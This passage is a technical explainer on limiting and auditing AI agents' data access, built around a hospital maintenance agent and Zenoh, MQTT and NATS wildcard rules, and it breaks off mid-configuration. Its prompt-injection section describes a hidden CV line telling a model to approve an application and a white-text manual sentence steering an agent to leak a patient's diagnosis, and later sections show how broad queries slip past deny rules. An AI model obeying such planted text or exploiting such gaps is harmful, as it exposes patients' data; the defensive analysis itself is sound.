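# Scoped and auditable data access for AI agents

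## What does it mean to limit an agent's access to data?

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may use which data, and for what purpose. Its main ideas developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, as many people began to share single large computers. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes its own tool calls and queries to carry out a task. For example, a person types a request in ordinary language, and the model calls a search function, reads the result, queries a database, and continues until it has an answer. Limiting an agent's access means setting what it may read, which updates it may receive, and which queries it may run on a database, and keeping a record of the data it received.

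Take a hospital group whose maintenance department runs an agent. The managers want these limits:

- The agent may read `north/ward3/room12/temperature`, and the same reading from other rooms.
- It may not read `north/ward3/patients/p81/diagnosis`.
- It may ask a database table, `admissions`, only for counts by ward, so that it can plan noisy work for quiet weeks.
- It may search the maintenance manuals.

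The names with slashes are keys. A key is the full hierarchical name of one piece of data, here running from the site (`north`) through ward and room to a sensor. A scope is the set of data and operations that someone or something may use. The four lines above describe the agent's intended scope, which is what the person who wrote the rules meant to permit. The scope that the hospital's software actually permits can differ from the intended one, sometimes by a lot.

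### Who is asking, and what they may have

Before a server returns a room temperature, it must authenticate the requester and authorize the request. Authentication establishes who is making the request, for instance by checking a password or a cryptographic certificate. Authorization determines what that requester is allowed to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder whose design principles still appear in security textbooks, calls the entity that holds authorizations a "principal" and defines it as the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. A principal can be a person, a service or an agent. A resource is whatever the principal wants to use, such as a key, a stream of readings, a table or a collection of manuals. An authorization links a principal to a resource and specifies an operation, because permission to read a thermostat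 doesn't include permission to set it.

Accountability is a good reason to give the agent its own identity. If it logs in with the facilities manager's password, every server will give it the manager's permissions, including access to staff files, and every log will record its actions under the manager's name. Because the servers can't distinguish the agent from the manager, no rule can treat them differently.

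### Reading, subscribing and querying

An agent can get data by reading a named item, by subscribing to future items, or by querying a store that computes an answer. An access check that works for one of these methods can fail badly for another.

Reading is the simple case because the name in a request determines what comes back, so the server only needs to check the name. For example, when an agent requests `north/ward3/room12/temperature`, the server compares that name with the rules and either returns the value or refuses.

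A subscription is a standing request to receive every new value under a name or a set of names. If the server checks permission only at the start, an agent that subscribed on Monday will keep receiving values after the hospital withdraws permission on Thursday. Saltzer and Schroeder asked for a check on every access to every object. They were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the results of earlier checks, because those results must all be updated when permissions change. They had no painless way to withdraw permission while data is in use. Letting the reader finish may expose data that the owner has just realised is sensitive, while cutting the reader off may ruin legitimate work.

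Queries are harder still. A queryable store computes an answer to a request instead of only handing over a stored item. Suppose that `admissions` has a column for diagnosis, and compare two requests in SQL, the usual language for querying databases:

`SELECT ward, COUNT(*) FROM admissions GROUP BY ward`

`SELECT ward, COUNT(*) FROM admissions WHERE diagnosis = 'tuberculosis' GROUP BY ward`

Both queries read the `admissions` table and return a short column of counts by ward, but only the one without the diagnosis filter is within the intended scope. A rule that lets the agent read `admissions` would allow both queries, and would also let the agent read every patient's row. The check therefore has to examine the query, or the store has to offer only the plain ward count.

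Saltzer and Schroeder mostly set this kind of indirect access aside because its mechanics differed so much from those of direct access, though they saw no conceptual reason to separate the two. Their example was a program that asks a database for the average of numbers it may not read directly. Searching the manuals also belongs with the queries, because the search engine picks the passages that best match the agent's words, so nobody can list in advance what the agent will receive.

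### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The standard rule for how much access to allow is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as giving every program and every user the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs and users to investigate when something leaks. They paired it with what people now call default deny, where the system refuses any access that no rule allows. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the hospital forgets to allow a sensor, the agent fails and someone complains, whereas if access is open by default and the hospital forgets to forbid a patient record, everything appears to work. Under default deny, a new branch of keys for the ward's pharmacy stays closed to the maintenance agent until someone writes a rule to open it.

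It is hard to limit an agent to "what the job needs" because the access it needs changes from task to task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs access to that issue and write access to its comment box, and nothing else in the developer's account. But nobody can know this before the developer types the task, and the next task may be to summarise the issue, which needs no write access. A fixed scope that covers a month of maintenance jobs will give the agent more access than it needs for nearly every one of them.

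One response is to work out the scope for each task automatically. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that creates a disposable agent for each task and passes it only the data that a "data minimizer" selects. The minimizer's policy is a prompt that the system keeps optimising, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as language models. The framework sensibly adds a fixed, rule-based firewall for the constraints that must hold.

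What makes a check strong enough to bear that weight? Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, gave the answer that the field still uses. He described a reference monitor, which compares every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program with a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism that implements the monitor has to meet three requirements:

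- It is tamper-proof.
- It always runs.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson found that real products failed these requirements. The GCOS III operating system suspended its memory checks while its own supervisor program ran, and counting the supervisor as part of the monitor would have meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was too many. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, still cites his report in its entry for *general reference monitor concept*, and extends the idea to any mechanism that enforces a constraint. A component that can refuse a request or withhold an answer is an enforcement point, and Anderson's requirements are a fair way to judge one.

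### The confused deputy

A reference monitor can confirm that a program holds an authority but may be unable to tell for whom the program is using it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates this with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the licence and let it overwrite the billing information.

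Every check in this story worked as designed. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and grant the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no token for that file to give.

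The hospital can reproduce the problem with a simple test. A contractor who is allowed to file repair tickets but not to access `admissions` asks the agent how full ward 3 is. The agent has access to `admissions`, so the database accepts its query as a permitted one from a valid principal, and the contractor gets the number.

### Programs that write their own queries

Hardy's compiler was a fixed program, so someone with enough patience could have checked every line that wrote to a file. Similarly, when a developer writes a dozen queries for an ordinary hospital dashboard, a colleague can review them before it uses any patient data. But an agent's queries do not exist until it runs. Christodorescu and colleagues write that "there is no fixed program to analyze", because the agent in effect writes many small programs as it goes.

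An agent also joins sources that people once joined by hand. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, observes that a more autonomous agent builds its queries, picks which sources to combine and retrieves more than it returns, without a person inspecting each step. A filter on the final answer cannot protect data that has already passed into a query, a tool's input or the agent's memory. In the hospital, the count for ward 3 might rise by one in the same hour that room 12 warms up. The agent is permitted to see both readings, and together they suggest that someone has just moved into room 12.

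The last difference is that text an agent reads as data can change what it does next. This is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The developer thinks of the CV as data and the scoring request as an instruction, but the model receives both as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into database queries, has a proper fix because a database can always keep a user's input separate from its commands. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies.

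An attacker could reach the hospital's agent through the manuals it reads. A PDF from a boiler supplier could contain a sentence in white type that tells the agent to look up patient p81's diagnosis and include it in the next parts order. Telling the agent to ignore all instructions in documents would not work well, since a maintenance manual is mostly instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that agents often need to pick up new instructions as they work, for instance from a tool's documentation, so the difficulty is separating out the harmful ones.

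Indirect prompt injections usually fail, but every model tested in a large public competition was vulnerable to some of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since appeared, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that similar competitions continued through August 2026, with theft of private data among the scenarios. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who keeps trying has good odds. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Training models to give more weight to trusted instructions helps, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026)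 concludes that some risk remains as long as instructions and untrusted content share one context.

### Why an instruction is not an access rule

A developer could write the hospital's four limits into the system prompt, the standing text placed before every conversation, but using only the prompt would not meet Anderson's requirements. The model would be enforcing the limits, and the requester's own words can influence the model, which nobody can test completely. Christodorescu and colleagues object that if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker will look for the other 1%.

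*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared telling an agent not to use certain tools with hiding those tools from it. The test used a registry of 507 tools and 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role, for example by having the user claim to be the chief financial officer. With no guidance, three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. With a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, the rates fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a proxy outside the model hid the forbidden tools from the model, the rate was zero.

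These figures need some care because the models are small, Uppala tried only one prompt template, and the set-up forced the model to pick a tool every time. In a further trial that let models decline to call a tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of the requests it had no permitted way to satisfy, so its 11.5% is probably higher than it would be in use. Llama made no call for only 13% of them. The zero follows from the design, since a model cannot pick a tool that is not on its list, and the proxy checks again when a call arrives. The experiment also covered only tools, not keys or rows. Still, the prompt cut violations by between a quarter and more than nine-tenths, depending on the model, and an operator could not have known beforehand which result to expect.

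Another objection, which may matter more from day to day, is that developers rewrite prompts all the time. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a study of agents that query company databases, warns that if the model that writes the queries also determines what a user may see, every prompt change becomes a possible security regression. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training body, reach the same conclusion that the system should apply the user's permissions when it retrieves the data, before anything reaches the model.

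With the check outside the model, the poisoned boiler manual can still cause the agent to request p81's diagnosis, but the server will refuse. The manual can also cause the agent to email the ward counts to a stranger, and no read rule will prevent that, because the agent is allowed to read them. An access rule limits which data an injected instruction can reach, but it doesn't control what happens to the data the agent is allowed to read. That separate problem is more serious where, as Help Net Security reports, a single agent combines sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

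### Two tests

Any mechanism meant to limit an agent's access to data should be judged on whether it enforces the intended scope and whether someone can later show what it disclosed.

Enforcement is judged by whether access matches what the hospital intended. A rule that opens all of `admissions` can work exactly as configured and still fail this standard, because it may expose more than the hospital meant to share. Disclosure requires an audit record, which is a stored entry that shows who requested what, under which rule, and what came back. A log line showing only that the maintenance agent queried `admissions` and that the server allowed it is not enough, because the agent could have received either a table of ward counts or a list of patients.

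A mechanism can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose that patient p81 asks in March whether the maintenance agent ever obtained the diagnosis. If the server refuses such reads but keeps no record, the hospital can only point to its current rules, which may have been different in January. If the server keeps full records but has loose rules, the hospital can answer, but the answer may be yes. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliable recording could replace prevention, much as the damage to a forced filing cabinet reveals a break-in. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on recording because a clever intruder can erase the traces. The hospital therefore needs to keep the record somewhere the agent cannot write.

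## How do hierarchical names and wildcards describe a set of data?

The key `north/ward3/room12/temperature` has four chunks joined by slashes. The hospital's keys form a tree, called a namespace, and the keys that begin with `north/ward3` form one branch.

An access rule can cover a whole branch by using a pattern, which is an expression with wildcards that denotes a set of keys. In the notation of Zenoh, a system for sharing and querying data across a network, `north/ward3/**` denotes every key on the ward 3 branch. The software compares each key with the pattern when it encounters the key, rather than storing a list of matching keys, so a rule written today will also cover a sensor installed in room 14 next year.

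That convenience can also expose data by accident. If the ward's new pharmacy publishes its stock levels under `north/ward3/pharmacy`, an existing rule on `north/ward3/**` already allows access to them, so default deny doesn't protect them. *Subjects & wildcards*, a guide to the NATS messaging system, warns that a subscription to a whole branch also receives data under names created later. NATS lets a program publish under a new name without declaring it first, so nothing prompts an administrator to review the rules.

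The server also compares the chunks only as text. The second chunk means a ward only because of the hospital's naming convention. If one installer puts the floor there instead, patterns that rely on the ward's position will select the wrong data.

### What each wildcard matches

Zenoh, NATS and MQTT each have their own wildcards. MQTT is a messaging protocol common among sensors and other small devices. Zenoh calls a pattern a key expression, and MQTT calls it a topic filter. NATS joins its chunks with dots. The table applies each system's definitions to hospital names. The definitions come from Zenoh's *Key Expressions* specification and library documentation, the MQTT 5.0 standard from the standards body OASIS, and the NATS guide.

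| System | Wildcard | Stands for | Example pattern | Matches | Does not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenoh | `*` | exactly one chunk | `north/*/temperature` | `north/ward3/temperature` | `north/temperature` |
| Zenoh | `$*` | any characters within a chunk, or none | `north/ward$*` | `north/ward3`, `north/ward` | `north/lab`, `north/ward3/room12` |
| Zenoh | `**` | zero or more chunks, in any position | `north/**/temperature` | `north/temperature`, `north/ward3/room12/temperature` | `north/ward3/humidity` |
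| MQTT | `+` | exactly one chunk, which may be empty | `north/+` | `north/ward3`, `north/` | `north`, `north/ward3/room12` |
| MQTT | `#` | zero or more chunks, only at the end | `north/ward3/#` | `north/ward3`, `north/ward3/room12` | `north/ward30` |
| NATS | `*` | exactly one chunk | `north.*.temperature` | `north.ward3.temperature` | `north.ward3.room12.temperature` |
| NATS | `>` | one or more chunks, only at the end | `north.ward3.>` | `north.ward3.room12` | `north.ward3` |

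In Zenoh and MQTT, but not in NATS, a branch wildcard also matches the parent key, the one at the top of the branch. Suppose ward 3 publishes its current occupancy under the ward's own key. An engineer who moves the hospital from NATS to MQTT and translates `north.ward3.>` as `north/ward3/#` will also give the agent the occupancy figure. The faithful translation is `north/ward3/+/#`, or `north/ward3/*/**` in Zenoh, because the extra wildcard requires at least one chunk below the ward.

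In MQTT, topics that begin with `$` hold data about the messaging system itself, and OASIS forbids a server to match them with a filter that starts with a wildcard. So `$SYS/#` matches `$SYS/monitor/Clients`, but `#` and `+/monitor/Clients` don't. The rule applies only when `$` is the first character of the whole topic, so `#` would still match a branch called `north/$patients`.

Zenoh keeps its administration keys under a chunk `@`, and a program can use some of them to change a router's configuration while it is running. In Zenoh's source code, a wildcard never matches a chunk that begins with `@`, wherever it appears in the key, so a pattern has to include that chunk explicitly. If the hospital had named its patient branch `north/ward3/@patients`, then `north/ward3/**` would not match any key in that branch.

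NATS reserves names that begin with `$` for its own subsystems, including its key-value store. Its guides don't say that wildcards skip these names, and the *Subjects* page describes subscribing to `>` as a way to monitor all messages, subject to permissions. It is safest to assume that `>` matches the reserved names unless a permission blocks them.

Zenoh's manual, specification and code differ slightly in how they treat wildcards. The manual page *Abstractions* compares `**` to a regular expression that matches "absolutely anything", and in the specification `**` on its own matches every key expression. In the code, however, `**` doesn't match keys with an `@` chunk. The specification's grammar also leaves out `$*`, which the manual and the code both support. Anyone who writes access rules for Zenoh should test the patterns on the version they run.

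### Matching, inclusion and overlap

Write K(P) for the set of keys that a pattern P denotes. Access checks depend on three relations:

- P matches a key k if k ∈ K(P).
- P includes another pattern Q if K(Q) ⊆ K(P), which means that P matches every key that Q matches.
- P and Q overlap if K(P) ∩ K(Q) ≠ ∅, which means that at least one key matches both.

Zenoh's *Struct keyexpr* documentation defines inclusion and overlap this way, but calls overlap "intersection". The sets contain possible keys, whether or not data exists under them. For example, `a/*` and `*/a` overlap because both match `a/a`, even if nobody has published anything there.

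Software compares these sets by comparing the chunks of their patterns from the left. It can't list the sets' members, since a pattern with `**` matches infinitely many possible keys. The procedures below cover literal chunks, `*` and `**`.

To decide whether P matches a key:

1. If P has no chunks left, answer yes if the key has none left either, and otherwise no.
2. If P begins with `**`, try two routes and answer yes if either succeeds. Remove the `**` and compare the rest of P with the key. Or, if the key has a chunk left, keep the `**`, remove the key's first chunk and compare again.
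3. If P begins with anything else, its first chunk must be `*` or identical to the key's first chunk. If so, remove both chunks and compare what remains. If not, or if the key has no chunks left, answer no.

You can check whether P includes Q by following the same steps with Q in place of the key, except that the answer at step 3 is no if Q begins with `**`, because a single chunk of P can't cover runs of every length.

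To decide whether P and Q overlap:

1. If neither has any chunks left, answer yes.
2. If either begins with `**`, again try two routes. Remove the `**` and compare what remains. Or, if the other pattern has a chunk left, keep the `**`, remove the other pattern's first chunk and compare again.
3. Otherwise both must have a chunk left, and the two chunks must be identical or one of them must be `*`. If so, remove both and compare what remains. If not, answer no.

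Each step removes at least one chunk, so the procedures always finish. Several `**` wildcards can make them repeat work, but storing intermediate answers keeps them fast, because two patterns of m and n chunks have only (m + 1)(n + 1) pairs of remainders. The same procedures work for the other systems once their wildcards are translated. MQTT's `+` and `#` become `*` and `**`, and NATS's `>` becomes `*/**`. A full implementation also needs the exceptions for `$` and `@`, and a similar comparison of characters for `$*`.

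The pattern `north/ward3/**` includes `north/ward3/*/temperature`. Both start with the chunks `north` and `ward3`, so the procedure only has to compare `**` with `*/temperature`, and `**` covers both `*` and `temperature`. The second pattern does not include the first, because the single chunk `*` cannot cover `**`. For example, the key `north/ward3/door` matches only `north/ward3/**`.

The hospital should worry about `north/ward3/**` and `north/*/patients/**` because these patterns overlap. Their first chunks are identical, `*` matches `ward3`, and the `**` in the first pattern can match `patients`, which leaves `**` in both. One key they share is `north/ward3/patients/p81/diagnosis`, which the agent must not read. Neither pattern includes the other, since only `north/ward3/**` matches `north/ward3/room12/temperature` and only `north/*/patients/**` matches `north/ward4/patients/p90/diagnosis`.

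A subscription to `north/ward3/**` would deliver diagnoses from the forbidden patient branch, but an access check that rejects only patterns wholly inside that branch would allow it, because the pattern also matches data elsewhere. To protect a branch, the check must therefore reject any pattern that overlaps it. Inclusion is the right test for deciding whether a permission covers a request, because the whole request must lie inside the permission.

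The inclusion procedure sometimes returns no when the correct answer is yes. Suppose a rule permits `north/*/**` and the agent requests `north/**/temperature`. Every key that matches the request has at least one chunk after `north`, namely `temperature`, so the rule includes the request. But the procedure returns no when it compares `*` with `**`. Zenoh's code in release 1.9.0 works the same way and gives the same wrong answer. Version 1.10, which Zenoh (2026) released in August, focuses on speed and measuring delays, so it probably has the same flaw.

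As with default deny, it is safer to wrongly decide that a permission doesn't cover a request than to wrongly decide that it does. An exact test is possible because these patterns are simple regular expressions, and standard methods can decide whether one regular expression includes another. An easier fix is to write the rule as `north/**`, if it is harmless for the rule to also cover the parent key `north`.

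### One set, several spellings

Both `north/**/*` and `north/*/**` would mean everything at least one chunk below `north`. Zenoh accepts only `north/*/**`, because it requires every pattern to be in canonical form, which is meant to give each set of keys exactly one spelling. Four rewrites produce it:

- `**/**` becomes `**`.
- `**/*` becomes `*/**`.
- `$*$*` becomes `$*`.
- `$*` alone in a chunk becomes `*`.

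When each set has only one spelling, software can check whether two rules cover the same keys by comparing their text. Zenoh's code can rewrite expressions into that spelling, but it treats a leading or trailing slash as an error instead of correcting it.

MQTT topic filters have no canonical form, so different filters can match the same topics. For example, `+/#` matches exactly the same topics as `#`, because every topic has at least one chunk and a trailing `/#` also matches its parent. OASIS advises server developers to consider limiting access to broad filters such as `#`, but blocking only the text `#` leaves the same topics accessible through `+/#`.

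Shared subscriptions in MQTT can also cause an access check to miss a match. A shared subscription splits its messages between several programs, and its filter takes the form `$share/crew/north/ward3/#`, where `crew` names the group. The server ignores the first two chunks when it matches topics, so this filter selects the same data as `north/ward3/#`. A check that compares the raw text with a rule on `north/ward3/#` will find no match, so it should strip the prefix and then compare sets of keys with the inclusion or overlap procedure.

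### Names that mean different things to different software

Canonical form settles how to write the wildcards, but not the characters in the names. OASIS requires MQTT servers to compare names character by character and forbids them to change the names first. So `Ward3` and `ward3` are different, as are `/north` and `north`. Zenoh doesn't normalise Unicode, the standard encoding for text, in which an accented letter such as "é" can be either one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, so two ward names can look identical on screen and still be different keys.

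A strict comparison of names is safe as long as every component interprets them the same way. For example, MQTT treats the two dots in `north/ward3/../ward4/door` as ordinary text, so a rule on `north/ward3/#` covers the topic. If a storage program then uses the topic as a file path, the operating system will read the two dots as "go up one level" and open ward 4's file. Any clean-up of a name should happen before the access check, and every later step should use the cleaned name.

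Wildcard characters inside names cause a similar problem. According to the NATS guide, if a program publishes to `orders.*.created`, the server treats the asterisk as a literal character and delivers the message under that name without an error. Solace's *MQTT Topic Structure and Syntax*, a manual for a message server that connects several protocols, says that the asterisk is an ordinary character to MQTT clients but a wildcard in Solace's own protocol. The same is true of `>` at the end of a topic. The manual warns that Solace clients that subscribe to such a topic may receive additional traffic, because the subscription matches a whole branch instead of a single topic.

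Agents make this more likely, because a language model often fills in part of the name. For example, a tool might take a room from the agent and insert it into `north/ward3/{room}/temperature`. If the agent supplies `patients/p81`, the tool will request the patient's body temperature. If it supplies `**`, the tool will request every temperature on the ward, including those of patients. The tool should accept only a single chunk made of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, the characters NATS recommends for names.

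### Designing the tree

Many access problems start with how the data is named, before anyone writes a rule. If the maintenance agent requests room temperatures with `north/**/temperature`, the pattern will also match patients' body temperatures if the nurses' monitors publish to names like `north/ward3/patients/p81/temperature`. The narrower `north/*/*/temperature` avoids this by fixing the number of chunks, but it would stop matching the room temperatures if the hospital added a chunk for the floor.

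Zenoh's manual recommends a strict hierarchy, in which a pattern that ends in a wildcard always selects one type of data. It also advises against mixing two kinds of information in one chunk, and recommends `robot/12` over `robot12`. The hospital's names don't follow this advice, because `ward3` combines a type of place with its number. As a result, only `ward$*` can select the wards and leave out the laboratory, and `$*` is slower than `*` in Zenoh and has no equivalent in MQTT or NATS. If the key were `north/ward/3/room/12/temperature`, the pattern `north/ward/*/room/*/temperature` would work in Zenoh and translate directly into the other two. It also couldn't match a patient's temperature, because it requires the chunk `room`.

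The order of the chunks also matters. NATS suggests putting broad categories first and specific ones later, and for access control the most useful broad category is probably sensitivity. A hospital starting afresh could put every key under either `building` or `clinical`. The patterns `building/**` and `clinical/**` can never overlap because their first chunks differ. The two kinds of data would stay separate as the hospital added wards or pharmacies, provided that people published clinical data under `clinical`. In the existing tree, every ward's branch mixes thermostat data with diagnoses, so each rule has to separate them again.

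### What one tree cannot express

A tree has one order of chunks and suits questions that follow that order. Ward 3 is easy to select because it is a branch. Selecting everything about patient p81 is much harder. The patient may have spent Monday on ward 3 and Tuesday on ward 4, and the laboratory may have filed a blood test under `north/lab/sample5523/result`, which doesn't contain the patient's number. The patient also has a row in the `admissions` table, which has no key.

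Zenoh can match `p81` at any position in a key with `**/p81/**`. This finds the patient's keys on both wards but misses the blood test, and if the boiler room has a pump called p81, it also returns `north/plant/p81/pressure`. MQTT and NATS allow their multi-level wildcards only at the end, so the nearest MQTT filter is `+/+/patients/p81/#`, which works only as long as `patients` stays at the third level.

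A single pattern can't make exceptions. Describing "everything on ward 3 except patients" requires a combination of rules, or a trick such as Zenoh's `@` chunk. A pattern also can't depend on facts outside the name, such as whether room 12 is empty today.

One remedy is a second tree, where the hospital could publish each clinical reading again under `patients/p81/...`, including the blood test, so that `patients/p81/**` selects them all. Subscriptions keep working as before, and new results are covered automatically. But every reading now has two names. If an administrator closes `north/ward3/patients/**` and forgets the copy, the data stays available to anyone with access to the second tree. A program also has to match each reading to a patient when it publishes the copy, and a mistake there puts one patient's results in another's branch.

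Attributes, or tags, avoid the copies. Each item carries labels such as `patient=p81` and `type=clinical`, and a rule refers to the labels, so it can cut across wards and systems. But the name alone no longer determines whether access is allowed. A Zenoh request can include parameters after the key expression, but routers use only the key expression to route it, so a store or some other component that can see the labels would have to check them. It is also harder to decide in advance whether a subscription is safe, because the labels of future messages don't exist yet. And whoever writes the labels controls access. If a missing `clinical` label makes a result readable, a laboratory program that omits the label exposes the result, so the rules should require a label that permits access and refuse unlabelled data.

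The hospital could also list the keys explicitly. A list is easy to review and can include the blood test while leaving out the pump, but it goes out of date quickly. Under default deny, the agent can't read results that arrive after someone compiled the list, which is inconvenient but safe. It is more awkward when a key stays on the list but its meaning changes, for example when a treatment room becomes an office and its sensor keeps the old name.

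For a one-off request, such as a patient asking for a copy of their records, an explicit list is probably best, since a person can check it before anything leaves the hospital. A second tree makes sense if staff ask for data by patient every day. Tags suit questions that nobody can predict, as long as the hospital trusts the programs that write the tags. The maintenance agent needs none of these, because its work and the existing tree are both organized by building.

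## When does a rule on a pattern stop a read or a subscription?

Suppose the hospital forbids its maintenance agent to query `north/*/patients/**`. The agent then queries `north/ward3/**` and gets the diagnoses along with the door and temperature readings. This can happen in Zenoh even when the rule is correctly written and enabled, because Zenoh doesn't apply a rule to every request that overlaps its pattern.

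### How Zenoh applies its rules

A Zenoh program reads its access rules from a configuration file. Zenoh's *Access Control*, the manual page on the subject, divides the file into rules, subjects, policies and a default. Here is a first attempt for the router that connects the agent to the rest of the hospital:

```json
{
  "access_control": {
    "enabled": true,
    "default_permission": "allow",
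    "rules": [
      { "id": "no patient queries",
        "permission": "deny",
        "flows": ["ingress"],
        "messages": ["query"],
        "key_exprs": ["north/*/patients/**"] }
    ],
    "subjects": [
      { "id": "maintenance agent",
        "cert_common_names": ["agent.maintenance.example"] }
    ],
    "policies": [
      { "rules": ["no patient queries"],
        "subjects": ["maintenance agent"] }
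    ]
  }
}
```

A rule covers specific message types under specific key expressions, in one or both directions. The direction is `ingress` for messages arriving at the router and `egress` for messages leaving it. A rule with no direction specified applies to both.

Requests and the data that answers them have different message types. An agent sends `declare_subscriber` to start a subscription, and the router passes on a `put` for each new value and a `delete` for each removed value. For a one-off request, the agent sends a `query` and receives one or more `reply` messages. A store sends `declare_queryable` to offer its answers. Zenoh also has three message types for liveliness, which lets programs see which others are connected. If each patient monitor announced itself with a liveliness token under the patient's key, an agent could find out which patients had monitors attached, and a rule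 on `query` and `reply` wouldn't stop it.

A subject describes connecting programs by certificate name, username, network interface or a combination of these, each given as a list. A program must match at least one entry in every list the subject contains. A missing list matches anything, so a subject with no lists matches every program that connects. Because a program must match every list, it is easy to make a deny rule too narrow. If the hospital describes the agent by its certificate and the wired network, the deny rule stops applying when someone moves the agent to Wi-Fi.

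A policy connects rules to subjects. For each message, the router's decision then comes down to these steps:

1. Find the policies whose subjects match the program at the other end of the connection.
2. Among their rules, keep those that name this message type and direction and have a key expression that includes the message's own.
3. If any of the remaining rules denies the message, block it. Otherwise, if any of them allows it, let it through.
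4. If no rules remain, apply the default.

An explicit deny therefore overrides an explicit allow, however specific the allow is. The hospital can't deny `north/*/patients/**` and make an exception for a bed sensor at `north/ward3/patients/p81/bed`. It can only make exceptions to a larger permission by denying a small part of it, and step 2 causes trouble when it does.

### Requests that a deny rule misses

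Step 2 checks whether the rule's pattern includes the whole request, so a rule does not apply if the request is a superset of its pattern or only partly overlaps it, as Zenoh warns. The table shows how this affects the rule on `north/*/patients/**` when the default is to allow.

| The agent's query | How it relates to the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `north/ward3/patients/p81/diagnosis` | The rule includes it | Blocked |
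| `north/ward3/patients/**` | The rule includes it | Blocked |
| `north/ward3/**` | They partly overlap | Let through |
| `north/**` | It includes the rule | Let through |

The router stops an agent's query for one diagnosis but lets through a query for everything in the building. An agent that hasn't been told how the hospital arranged its keys may well send the broader query without malicious intent, just to see what is there.

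The router then forwards the query for `north/ward3/**`, and the patient store replies with an item under `north/ward3/patients/p81/diagnosis`. According to the manual, a reply's key expression can differ from its query's. If the hospital had also denied outgoing `reply` messages, the router would have matched this longer key against the rule and blocked the item, while letting the door readings through. The first attempt covers only `query`, so the diagnosis reaches the agent.

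Subscriptions have the same gap. A deny rule on `declare_subscriber` does not stop a subscription to `north/ward3/**`, so the hospital also needs a rule on outgoing `put` and `delete` messages. `delete` is easy to forget because it carries no new value, but its key can still contain a patient's number.

Switching the default to deny doesn't fix this on its own. Suppose the hospital allows `north/ward3/**` and denies `north/*/patients/**`. The allow rule fully covers a query for `north/ward3/**`, while the deny rule only partly overlaps it, so the router lets the query through.

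Zenoh's mistaken answer about `north/*/**` and `north/**/temperature` would also matter more in a deny rule. If the access check has the same flaw, a deny rule would let a forbidden request through, while an allow rule would only refuse a legitimate one.

AWS IoT, Amazon's cloud service for connected devices, has a similar problem with a different cause. Its access policies use `*` and `?` as wildcards, and AWS's *Publish/Subscribe policy examples* explains that MQTT's `#` and `+` are not wildcards there. AWS's *Identify misconfigured IoT policies using Amazon Web Services IoT Device Defender* describes a customer who wants a device to receive everything under `building` except the control room. The customer allows subscriptions to `building/*` and denies `building/control_room/#`. The device can still subscribe to `building/control_room/data1` because the policy treats `#` as an ordinary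 character. An AWS audit check flags policies with this mistake.

Ending the denied pattern in `*` would block that subscription but not one to `building/#`, which also delivers the control room's messages. The text `building/#` doesn't match the corrected denial because it doesn't begin with `building/control_room/`. To block those messages, the customer also has to deny their delivery.

### Checks that close the gap

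A safe design needs different tests for permissions and prohibitions. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be the patterns that the agent may use, D₁, …, Dₘ the patterns that are closed to it, and Q the pattern it requests. The software should accept Q only if both of these conditions hold:

- K(Q) ⊆ K(Aᵢ) for at least one i, so some permission includes the whole request.
- K(Q) ∩ K(Dⱼ) = ∅ for every j, so the request overlaps no prohibition.

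It should refuse everything else (default deny). Before delivering each item, it should check the item's key k and send the item only if k matches at least one A and no D.

If a request passes, every key that matches it is permitted and none is forbidden. The delivery check is then needed only if someone later changes the rules, a store replies under a key that doesn't match the request, or the request check has a bug.

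Zenoh uses the inclusion test for both kinds of rule. That is the right test for permissions, so the hospital can get a safe result by setting the default to deny and writing only allow rules:

```json
"default_permission": "deny",
"rules": [
  { "id": "ask for room temperatures",
    "permission": "allow",
    "flows": ["ingress"],
    "messages": ["query", "declare_subscriber"],
    "key_exprs": ["north/*/room$*/temperature"] },
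  { "id": "receive room temperatures",
    "permission": "allow",
    "flows": ["egress"],
    "messages": ["reply", "put"],
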